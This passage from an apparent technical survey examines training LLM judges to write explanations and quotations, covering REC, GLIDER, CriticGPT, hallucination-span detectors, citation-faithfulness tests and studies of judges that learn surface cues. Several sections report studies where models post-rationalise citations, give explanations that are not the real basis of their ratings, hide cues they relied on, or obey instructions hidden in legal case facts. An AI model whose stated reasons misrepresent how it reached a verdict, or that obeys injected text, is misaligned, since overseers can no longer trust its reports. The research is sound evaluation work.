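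Model size also matters, though the evidence is thin. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B often skipped reasoning even when the researchers had switched it on, and it was the only size for which reasoning didn't improve agreement. Copying the gold-standard judge's reasoning added 0.8 points to the 4B judge and 3.4 to the 8B judge. Perhaps a larger model can follow the reasoning, while a smaller one mostly copies its form. But two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and rationales still lowered accuracy on some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks with a 13B model.

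Poor explanations can cancel the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which doesn't produce separate reasoning, to write the traces, the average Kendall's tau was 0.237 instead of 0.281. The human ratings were the same, although the filter may have kept different records for each model. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) found a much wider range, but it tested critiques that a reward model receives as input, so its evidence about targets is indirect. With LLaMA-7B as the base, accuracy on pairs that require reasoning was 55% without critiques and 70% with critiques from Command R+, a far larger model. With critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it fell to 43%, which is worse than guessing. The LLaMA2-7B-Chat critiques also lowered accuracy on safety pairs from 60% to 39%.

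The choice of baseline may matter most. A reasoning model trained to give only a score can no longer reason before rating, so a judge trained on reference explanations could outperform it without having learned anything from them. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone are a better baseline, because they could reason freely and learned from the same scores without seeing the reference reasoning. Compared with that baseline, reference explanations improved agreement by only the 0.8 and 3.4 points mentioned above, but they made a large difference once another model was being optimized for high scores.

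A score-only judge's performance also depends on how it is trained and how it reports its rating. In the TRACT experiments, judges trained with squared error that reported their expected rating did better without explanations than ordinary judges did with them. The score-only Prometheus used neither method, so some of its deficit may come from how it learned and reported scores rather than from the missing feedback.

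## Citations as training targets

A quotation makes an explanation quicker to check. Someone who doubts that the gift-wrapping summary leaves out the price can read the agent's one sentence about the price instead of the whole chat. That chat comes from a paper by Hsu and colleagues, who trained three judges, REC-8B, REC-12B and REC-70B, to write ratings, explanations and citations together. The number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions.

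### How REC learns to cite

The three judges started from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1-70B, and all learned from the same 139,746 examples. Only about one example in fifteen contains all three targets:

| What the model learns to write | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A preference between two responses | 110,665 | 79.2% |
| A rating, an explanation and citations | 9,202 | 6.6% |
| A rating on a set criterion | 9,000 | 6.4% |
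| An explanation, in most cases with a rating or preference | 5,713 | 4.1% |
| A summary of a chat, in five languages | 3,000 | 2.1% |
| Citations for another model's answer | 2,166 | 1.5% |

The citation examples probably make up a larger share of the target tokens, since a bare preference takes only a few.

An instruction-tuned model based on Llama-3.1-70B wrote these citation examples. Hsu and colleagues report that its judgements agreed with human labels 86% of the time, about as often as the human labellers agreed with one another. REC-70B started from the same base model, so it was probably learning how to do the task more than gaining knowledge from a stronger model.

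Following its prompt, the teacher read the task, the chat and the summary, answered Yes or No to whether the summary met one criterion, and wrote feedback. It then split the feedback into statements and, for each one, copied the sentences from the task or the chat that supported it. A program then dropped every record with a formatting error or a quotation that did not appear word for word in the source. This filter is strict enough to reject a one-letter difference. The paper prints the agent's sentence once with "cost" and once with "costs", and at most one of those versions could pass.

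When REC cites sources for another model's answer, its shortest mode only names the source document, and longer modes tie each citation to a claim, quote the passage, or do both. When REC acts as a judge, it always quotes, presumably because the source is a single chat and naming it wouldn't be useful. Quotations take longer to generate, so Hsu and colleagues are considering having the judge output the start and end positions of the passage instead. A program would then copy the text from the source. This would also prevent invented quotations, but the judge could still choose a poor passage.

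Hsu and colleagues trained the models with plain supervised fine-tuning for one epoch, meaning a single pass through the data. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also left out examples longer than 6,144 tokens. On eight H100 GPUs, the two smaller models took about 4.5 hours and the largest 5.5.

### How closely REC's citations match people's

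Three measures compare the sentences a judge cites, M, with the sentences a person cites, H:

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's citations that the person also chose, and recall is the share of the person's citations that the judge also chose. F1 is high only when both are high. Suppose a person cites only the agent's sentence to support the point about the missing price, while the judge cites that sentence, the customer's question and the remark about the birthday. The judge's recall is 1 because it included the person's only citation, but its two extra citations lower its precision to 1/3 and its F1 to 0.5.

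Hsu and colleagues tested their judges on 50 held-out customer-service chats, which Mistral-7B had summarised. Twelve annotators, all with graduate degrees in computer science or a related field, marked each rating and explanation as correct or not. If the explanation was correct, they also chose their own citations for its statements. Two annotators checked each judge. The table gives the citation F1 for each criterion, and in the last column the judge's lowest rating accuracy on any of the three:

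| Judge | Completeness | Faithfulness | Instruction following | Lowest rating accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| REC-8B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| REC-12B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
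| REC-70B | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Nine of the ten judges in the study had a rating accuracy of at least 0.92 on every criterion, and eight had an explanation accuracy of at least 0.95. The judges differed substantially only in their citations. Mistral-7B is the clearest case, since its explanations were correct at least 96% of the time but its citations hardly ever matched the annotators'. Evidently a judge can rate and explain well without being able to quote the evidence, at least on a task this easy. The ratings were only Yes or No, and if Yes was correct for most of the summaries, a judge that always answered Yes would have done about as well. Annotators could also skip outputs with invalid formatting, so some of these accuracies may cover only part of a judge's outputs.

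Fine-tuning clearly helped on completeness and faithfulness. Mistral-Nemo rose from 0.11 to 0.62 on completeness and from 0.29 to 0.60 on faithfulness when it became REC-12B, and REC-8B nearly matched REC-70B, a model about nine times its size. With only 50 chats, REC-70B's lead over Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on faithfulness is too small to be strong evidence that it is better.

On instruction following, training lowered the largest model's score from 0.73 to 0.50 and left Mistral-Nemo's unchanged. The training set contains 3,487 citation examples for instruction following and only 1,797 for completeness, so a shortage of data doesn't explain this. Hsu and colleagues found that their judges tend to cite a few extra sentences for instruction following to cover the whole conversation, while Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3 Opus are more selective. Extra citations would lower precision, and even one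 can reduce the score sharply because the answer key contains only sentences that both annotators chose. If one annotator cites the customer's question and the price and the other cites only the price, a judge that matches the first exactly gets an F1 of 0.67.

The judges are also less directly comparable than they appear in the table. The annotators wrote citations for each judge's own statements, so every judge had a different answer key. A judge that writes "the summary covers the key points" needs different evidence from one that points out the missing price.

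### Citations for other models' answers

Hsu and colleagues also tested REC on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using documents found by a search. ExpertQA contains 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields, and its citation measure, AutoAIS, is similar to recall. ALCE combines three question-answering datasets, and its citation measure is F1.

| Model | ExpertQA (AutoAIS) | ALCE (citation F1) |
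|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.4 | 42.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| REC-12B | 62.9 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.1 | 40.2 |
| REC-70B | 66.5 | 41.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4 | 60.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 40.5 |

On ExpertQA, REC-70B came first, 14 points above its base model. On ALCE, it gained less than two points from training, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and even Mistral-7B had better citations. REC's tendency to cite heavily may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks, because extra citations can only help recall but can lower F1. Hsu and colleagues emphasise that REC-70B has the best average of fluency, correctness and citation quality on ALCE, at 45.1. That lead comes mostly from fluency, where it scored 73.1 against GPT-4's 58.0.

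These results don't show whether citation targets improve ratings. REC-70B scored 93.5 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Llama-3.1-70B, but four-fifths of REC-70B's training examples were preferences of the kind RewardBench tests. Hsu and colleagues didn't train a version without the citations. They list as a limitation that they didn't compare REC with simpler ways of finding evidence. One such method is to pick the source sentence whose embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) is closest to the statement.

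All the models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so REC's lead is weak evidence of how it would rank today. Current models can copy a quotation much more reliably than Mistral-7B could, but the rest of the citation task is harder than copying.

### Existence, support and influence

In a good citation, the quotation must exist in the source and support the explanation, and the quoted passage must have influenced the rating. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful citation in nearly the same way. The cited document must be among those the model retrieved, support the statement, and have causally affected it.

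Suppose the judge writes that the gift-wrapping summary "leaves out the price" and adds one of these quotations:

| Quotation | In the chat? | Supports the explanation? | Passes REC's filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gift wrapping is $4.99 for each item" | No | It would if it were real | No |
| "My Bestie's birthday is coming up" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "We offer gift wrapping but it cost $4.99 per item" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

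The filter checks only whether the quoted text exists, so it keeps the irrelevant remark about the birthday, which the customer did make. It also can't be used to determine whether a judge gave the summary a 3 for the missing price or for its length, since the judge could use the same quotation in either case.

A judge trained on accurate quotations can still misquote when it assesses a new chat, so a developer should check those quotations against the chat too. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) builds this into a prompted judge, which must give a sentence number and an exact quotation from that sentence for every trait it scores.

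Support is much harder to achieve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation from treatment guidelines. A program checked the quotations, and an LLM judge decided whether they fully supported the claim. These are some of the results, as shares of each model's claims:

| Model | Has an exact quotation | Has full support |
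|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |

If Claude Opus 5 wrote the training data for a judge this way, about three in five of its claims would pass a verbatim filter without full support. The quotations at least partially supported 97.7% of the claims, so the usual fault was a quotation that covered only part of the claim. The missing evidence was often in the sections the model had read. When the researchers searched those sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

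These models were answering questions rather than judging, but a judge's explanation can easily have the same fault. "The summary gives the customer's question but leaves out the price" is a claim about two parts of the chat, and the agent's sentence alone supports only one. A developer could have a second model check each statement against its quotations and search the source again when the support is incomplete. That would probably improve the training data more than another check on the exact wording.

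### Whether the cited passage influenced the rating

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document to cite. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. The problem is hard to notice because such a citation can still be correct.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one of them for each sentence. The researchers copied four words of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, then ran the model again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon,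 the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. Three search agents, trained from the same model with a reward for correct answers, did no better. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a small improvement is still possible. The agents' rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, which came from a much larger model and a method that counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared.

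This test catches citations that follow matching words. It doesn't prove that the other citations were faithful, since a model may attach the right passage to an answer it already knew. For a judge, a more direct test is to delete the cited passage and see whether the rating changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the reasons for a prediction, provides two measures for this. Applied to a judge that gives rating r after reading input x and cites passage c, they are

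comprehensiveness = p(r | x) − p(r | x without c)

sufficiency = p(r | x) − p(r | c alone)

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the comparison keeps the original prediction fixed, so r is the same rating before and after the deletion. A large comprehensiveness value means the judge needed the passage. A sufficiency value near 0 means the passage was enough by itself. For a judge, "c alone" would be the chat cut down to the cited sentence, with the summary and rubric left in place.

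Suppose two judges each give the gift-wrapping summary a 3 with probability 0.8 and cite the agent's sentence. We then delete that sentence from the chat, so the summary no longer leaves out a price. A judge that compared the summary with the chat should now rate it higher. Its probability of a 3 might fall to 0.1, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A judge that based its rating only on the summary's length still gives a 3 with probability 0.8, so its comprehensiveness is 0.

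The test needs some care:

- The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Deleting the price should raise a rating for completeness. If the citation is evidence that a claim in the summary is true, deleting it should lower a rating for faithfulness.
- Repetition can hide influence. If the customer had answered "$4.99, that's fine", the judge could still find the price after the deletion.
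- Any gap in a chat might unsettle a judge, so the test needs a control in which the researcher deletes an uncited sentence of similar length.
- A judge that explains before it rates may write a different explanation after the deletion. Its ratings should be averaged over several runs of each version.

Training a judge to reproduce human citations doesn't guarantee a good result on this test. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that passages chosen by people don't necessarily have high sufficiency or comprehensiveness for a model. F1 against human citations measures how closely the judge's citations match people's, so a judge could improve its F1 without relying more on the passages it cites.

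A related experiment on legal decisions replaced the evidence instead of deleting it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case the same but swapped the statute or precedent that the model had named for an unrelated one. The seven open models they tested, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their outputs, but the swap changed the verdict in 0% to 22% of cases on one benchmark, 43% to 50% on another, and 30% to 77% on the remaining two. Some verdicts may rightly have stayed the same because the facts alone settled the case. But the models did respond to other input, as the five tested further obeyed an instruction hidden in the facts 73% to 96% of the time.

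Judges can also ignore evidence they have written down themselves. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. The claims studied had substantial evidence on both sides, and the instructions allowed a verdict that favoured neither. When judges picked a side anyway, most of them had usually already listed the evidence against their verdict. Two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

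REC writes its quotations last, so they can't influence its rating, although the quoted passage may have done so when REC read it in the chat. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reverses this order for prompted judges. The judge first takes notes with quotations from the source, then has to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them.

To test this, they left the texts unchanged and altered the labels shown to the judge, which attributed each summary to a language model or an older system. With ordinary prompting, the judges' choices and explanations moved towards the labels. Locking the evidence first made both much more stable. This is useful because judges rarely mention such cues in their explanations, as *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found. The result suggests that developers who want quotations to affect the rating should put them before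 it in the training target, although a judge could still choose quotations to suit a verdict it already favoured.

### Judges that quote the text they assess

REC quotes the source, but other judges quote the response. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic for computer code trained from a GPT-4 model. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the code. It writes no rating, and its quotations were never training targets. Contractors inserted bugs into code, described them, and rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

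A quotation could therefore earn a reward only by making the critique more useful to the contractor. Critics had no reference passage to copy, so two of them could quote different lines and do equally well. When CriticGPT writes a critique, a search through 28 samples also forces it to quote further passages and picks the best sample by the reward model's score plus a bonus for each quotation. The final version quotes about four passages on average. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Longer critiques find more bugs but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

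*GLIDER* (Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) is closer to REC because its quotations are training targets. The researchers trained a 3.8-billion-parameter judge to write its reasoning, then a list of highlighted words or phrases, then a score. Llama-3.1-70B produced the highlights in the synthetic data. Its prompt defined them as the words that "most influence the decision", but they are only guesses at what influenced the model's decision. The researchers don't describe checking these guesses, for example by deleting the highlighted words.

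Unlike Hsu and colleagues, they did train a version without this part of the target. The comparison is the most direct evidence here that citation targets can improve ratings:

| Test | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses, average correlation with reference scores | 0.480 | 0.534 |
| BigGen Bench (detailed criteria for each item) | 0.490 | 0.604 |
| Consistency of news summaries | 0.418 | 0.522 |
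| Feedback Bench | 0.759 | 0.774 |
| Pairs, average F1 | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| LiveBench (several instructions at once) | 0.542 | 0.654 |
| RewardBench, reasoning pairs | 0.904 | 0.888 |

Highlights raised the correlation on all seven tests with single responses. On pairs, nearly all the improvement came from LiveBench, MT-Bench and the easier chat questions, and the LiveBench and MT-Bench results vary by 0.04 to 0.06 between runs. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that picking out phrases helps the judge focus before it scores. That fits the order of the output, where highlights come before the score, and the larger gains on tests with several specific criteria. But like most tests of explanations, the experiment can't separate the effect of training on the highlights from the effect of writing them before the score. GLIDER also went through a second round of training, on better and worse judgements,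 so the gain may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning alone.

Three people who checked 100 of GLIDER's outputs found the highlights relevant about 90% of the time. But a reader's judgment of relevance is closer to a test of whether the highlighted text supports the score than of whether it influenced the score. The researchers also warn that GLIDER sometimes highlights words from the prompt instead of the response.

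A judge should quote the response, the source or both, depending on the fault. If the summary wrongly says that gift wrapping costs $9.99, the best evidence is that phrase together with the agent's sentence in the source. If the summary leaves out the price, it has no phrase to highlight for the omission. GLIDER could at most mark "the agent said that it could", while REC can quote the missing price from the source.

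### Detectors whose verdict is a quotation

Training on evidence passages has recently become common for detecting hallucinations, which are statements in a response that its source contradicts or doesn't support. These detectors mark the faulty words in the response, and this marked span is their main verdict. It therefore can't be a justification added afterwards to a verdict reached for other reasons. A detector may still choose the right span because of a surface cue.

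The simplest way to train on citations is to fine-tune a model to write out the faulty spans as a list, as *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) does with one of its models. Elsewhere, the paper selects hallucinated spans more often for training because faithful text is far more common. Training a judge on mostly good summaries could create a similar imbalance, with many quotations that show a summary is right and few that show where one is wrong.

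Other detectors learn from spans in two stages. In *SOPO* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model first learns from outputs selected because their spans best matched human annotations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the F1 between the model's spans and the human ones, with full reward when neither contains any spans. *HalluScope* (2026) uses the same two stages for models that also read images. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the output format and basic detection, then reinforcement learning rewards overlap between the predicted and reference spans. This reward gives partial credit to a detector that marks "costs $9.99" instead of "$9.99", whereas cross-entropy would penalise "costs" like any other wrong token.

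This approach needs accurate spans. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector on false statements made up by another small model, which is poor at marking exactly where they are. The researchers therefore reward the detector only for deciding correctly whether a response contains a hallucination. If reference citations are unreliable, a developer may likewise do better to train a judge on the rating alone than to teach it to quote the wrong passage.

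## How a judge can learn the wording instead of the quality

A judge can be trained on accurate explanations and quotations without learning to assess quality. It may copy the teacher's phrasing and usual criteria, predict the rating from a surface cue in the input, or write a fluent explanation unrelated to its rating. In each case, the output can match the reference judgement exactly, so a developer has to change the input to find out what the judge has learned.

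### A right judgement on the wrong basis

Suppose the teacher rates summaries mostly on completeness, and nearly all its explanations for a 3 contain the words "It leaves out". A judge trained on them reads a summary of the gift-wrapping chat that gives the price as $9.99 instead of $4.99. It writes "It leaves out the friend's birthday" and gives a 3. The criticism is true but trivial, and the judge never mentions the wrong price. Training encourages this because the loss penalises a correct criticism when its wording differs from the teacher's. Borrowed phrasing is harmless by itself, though, since a judge can write "It leaves out" every time and still be right about what is missing.

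A judge that relies on a surface cue can also mistakenly raise its rating when a summary hasn't improved. If one-sentence summaries nearly always got a 3 in training, and we add "They then said goodbye" to the original summary as a second sentence, the judge raises its rating to a 4 even though the price is still missing.

A good explanation can hide this. The same judge gives the original summary a 3 because of its length, then writes that the price is missing. That criticism is correct and matches the reference explanation, but it isn't the reason for the judge's rating.

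A judge that writes its rating first, like JudgeLM, is especially vulnerable to learning the wording instead of the quality. When the explanation comes first, the rating tends to depend on it, but the explanation can still have little to do with the summary. For instance, the judge might write a criticism only because the summary is short.

### Four judges on one another's tests

Judges that have learned such habits should do well on data like their training set and worse elsewhere. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, checked this by running four judges from 2023 on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two answers, from verdicts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Prometheus had learned to score one answer at a time, and Auto-J had learned both formats. The first three columns give the share of pairs judged correctly,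 and the last gives the Pearson correlation with the reference scores:

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, both answers at once | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, one answer at a time | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.864 |
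| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus clearly beat GPT-4 on its own test set but scored far below it on the others. The other three judges came within about seven points of GPT-4 on their own sets but did not beat it. The labels affect some of these comparisons. GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's test set, which gives GPT-4 an advantage there. The labels in Prometheus's set are the scores GPT-4 had been told to aim for.

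The largest drops came with a change of format. JudgeLM and PandaLM had not been trained to score answers one at a time, and their correlations on Prometheus's test were about 0.4. Prometheus had not been trained to compare two answers, and its accuracy on JudgeLM's test more than doubled when it could score them separately. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, did much better. When the format stayed the same, judges transferred fairly well in some cases. JudgeLM did almost as well on PandaLM's test as PandaLM itself, and Auto-J did better than PandaLM. The table is therefore stronger evidence that these judges had learned one format than that they had learned nothing about quality.

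Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench. The four judges, all trained on single questions and answers, were right on 49% to 55% of the items, compared with 67% for GPT-4. These are old judges built on weak base models, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about a judge trained today. Testing a judge on other people's data is still useful.

### Fixed criteria and attractive wrong answers

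In one of these experiments, which is directly relevant to favourite criteria, Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J and Prometheus to assess a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, and compared the results with those from the judges' usual general prompts. On a set of summaries with invented statements, Auto-J was right 53.1% of the time with the specific prompt and 53.5% with its usual one. Prometheus scored 44.5% and 46.6%, although it was designed to follow detailed criteria. GPT-4 scored 72.0%.

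Huang and colleagues conclude that the specific prompts had no effect because the judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions. That is plausible for factual accuracy, but at least one judge could still respond to a new criterion. On pairs that differ in safety, Auto-J's score rose from 71.8% with its usual prompt to 86.9% with a prompt about safety.

JudgeLM and PandaLM also kept to the output format they had learned when prompted to explain before giving a verdict. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so fine-tuning can't explain all of JudgeLM's drop.

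LLMBar, a set of response pairs, is the most relevant test for surface cues. Four of its five parts are adversarial. Each pair in them contains a correct answer and a wrong one that looks better, perhaps because it is longer or more fluent. The judges' accuracy on these four parts ranged from 16.5% to 46.8%, while GPT-4's ranged from 64.2% to 76.6%. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so unless the judges declared many ties, they must have preferred the wrong answer more often than the correct one.

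Fine-tuning may not have caused this preference. Huang and colleagues give no LLMBar results for the base models, which may have been just as easy to mislead before training. They suggest that a model trained to write fluent text also comes to prefer it. They cite a judge based on DeBERTa, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it. This judge did better than all four others on every adversarial part, but it led the best of them by only two points on one part and scored below 50% on three.

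### The judge as a classifier

Huang and colleagues attribute all these limits to fine-tuning on one task with one prompt, which they say turns a language model into a task-specific classifier overfitted to its training data. The conference version of the paper (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) keeps this explanation.

To support it, they trained three new judges on each of the four datasets. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its judgement as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a single new layer that predicts the verdict. The third was DeBERTa, about one-twentieth of Vicuna's size. On JudgeLM's test the three judges scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, and on Prometheus's test their correlations were 0.826, 0.846 and 0.835. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the items were too long for it.

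The ability to write therefore added almost nothing on these tests. The three judges also gave similar verdicts. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

This shows that the three learned much the same thing, but a classifier isn't necessarily a bad judge. If length predicts the rating in the training data, all three will learn to use it. If the reference ratings reflect real differences in quality plus random noise, all three will learn those differences, and they will again agree with one another more than with the references. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs data in which a cue such as length and the actual quality point to different ratings, as they do in LLMBar.

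A judge's confidence can help identify unfamiliar cases. Huang and colleagues measured how uncertain each judge was about the tokens it wrote, then subtracted the same measure for its base model to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning. JudgeLM's accuracy was 79.8% on the half of PandaLM's test where it was most confident by this measure, and 67.5% on a random half. In a later version of the work, they sent the less confident half to GPT-4 and reported about the same accuracy as using GPT-4 for every case, at half the cost. This method won't catch every surface cue, because a judge that relies on length can be very confident about every short summary.

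### A cue that gives the answer away

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, provide much clearer evidence of cue learning, because they knew what the cue was and could move it. Their judges read the log of an agent (a language model carrying out a task step by step) and name the step where it went wrong. In one log, the agent says that it has found a book and can now put it away, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found it. To recognise the mistake, a judge should need to compare the two steps.

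The logs come from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In each of 311 runs, an instruction was added at one step to make the agent go wrong, and the agent then continued. The log normally includes the agent's reasoning at each step, but this process accidentally left the reasoning fields empty after the faulty step. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning finds the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs without using any of the text.

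The first test, which Xu and Gao call input restriction, checks whether part of the input is enough to predict the label. They trained a simple word-count classifier that scores each step from that step's text alone and picks the one with the highest score. On tasks it hadn't trained on, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs. It still found 98.4% when they deleted stock phrases such as "repetitive loop", but only 21.2% when they removed the reasoning. A judge could therefore score well on this benchmark without comparing steps. The faulty step's text may contain traces of the added instruction, or it may state the mistake plainly enough to be identified on its own, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

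Input restriction shows that a cue exists, but a judge may not use it. The second test, cue following, moves the cue and leaves the error where it is. Let X be a run, f(X) the step the judge names, c(X) the step the cue points to, and τ(X) the same run after the cue has moved. The follow rate is

F = P[ f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X)) | f(X) = c(X), c(τ(X)) ≠ c(X) ]

The measure is the share of runs in which the judge's answer moves with the cue, counting only runs where the judge first picked the step the cue pointed to. Xu and Gao moved the cue by filling the empty reasoning fields after the error, so that the reasoning ran to step 30, the last step. They did this once with the same generic sentence in every field and once with task-related text that another model wrote.

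They ran both versions on prompted models and on judges they had fine-tuned to name the faulty step. They trained each fine-tuned judge twice, and the table gives the accuracy of both runs:

| Judge | Original logs | Generic sentence after the error | Task-related text after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 5.5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
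| Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned | 100.0%, 99.7% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |

On the original logs, even the 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1. Adding task-related text after the error lowered the fine-tuned judges' scores by 31 to 99 points and the two prompted models' scores by at most 9. The word-count classifier, which has no information about where the reasoning stops, also lost 9 points, so the wording of the added text explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' drop.

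The fine-tuned judges evidently depended on where the reasoning stopped, but the follow rate alone would have missed this, because at most 8.4% of their answers moved to step 30. The answers they got wrong moved to various steps after the error, mostly towards the end of the run, so the judges were doing something more complex than picking the last step with reasoning. A cue-following test should therefore also report how far accuracy falls.

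Added text does not by itself confuse these judges. When the researchers put the generic sentence into every step before the error, leaving the end of the reasoning in place, the two fine-tuned judges they tested performed no worse.

The larger judge had learned something besides this cue. With the task-related text in place, it scored 64% and 69%, better than either prompted model and about 20 points higher than before training. This could be real skill at finding errors, but it could also be a second cue, since the word-count classifier still found 91% of the errors in the same logs. The smaller judge had learned nothing else useful and scored worse than its untrained version.

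### What rewording the faulty step can show

Xu and Gao also had a model paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step. People checked 60 of the paraphrased passages, half of them from the step before the error, and found no important change of meaning. Both fine-tuned judges scored 99.6% before and after the paraphrasing, and the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 also stayed about the same.

These judges were trained on targets that contained only step numbers, without explanations, and the researchers reworded the input at test time. The experiment is therefore evidence that fine-tuning can teach a judge a cue, but it gives no sign that the judges depended on exact wording. It isn't strong evidence against such dependence either, because the reasoning still stopped at the faulty step, and a judge could use that to find the answer even if the rewording had removed another cue. The rewording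 was also fairly light, since the word-count classifier still found 273 of 285 errors without retraining.

### Faults that someone planted on purpose

The ALFAgent errors were artificial, and artificial errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Xu and Gao found signs of this on a second benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes planted errors with natural ones that agents made on their own. A classifier that reads only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two tied over the whole test set, finding 82 of 163 errors each, because about two-thirds of the errors were planted.

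Some of that difference comes from the kind of task, since all the coding errors were planted and most errors in the agent tasks were natural. Within the agent tasks alone, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, a gap that could be due to chance. But the wording of a step does seem to carry some sign that an error was planted. In a larger sample of agent tasks, a classifier that read the words of each step did better on planted errors than one that saw only features such as the step's position and length (64% against 45%), but slightly worse on natural errors (58% against 63%).

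Prometheus learned from responses that GPT-4 had made worse on purpose. If a deliberately mediocre response has recognisable phrasing, a judge can learn to recognise that phrasing instead of judging quality. This may partly explain why Prometheus did worse on answers from ordinary chat models.

Both of Xu and Gao's tests are easy to adapt to summaries. For input restriction, a developer could train a small classifier to predict the completeness rating from the summary alone. If the classifier does as well as the judge, then a judge can score high on that data without checking the summary against the chat. For cue following, the developer could lengthen the summary without adding information, or add the price without adding a sentence, and see whether the judge's rating rises only when the price is added.

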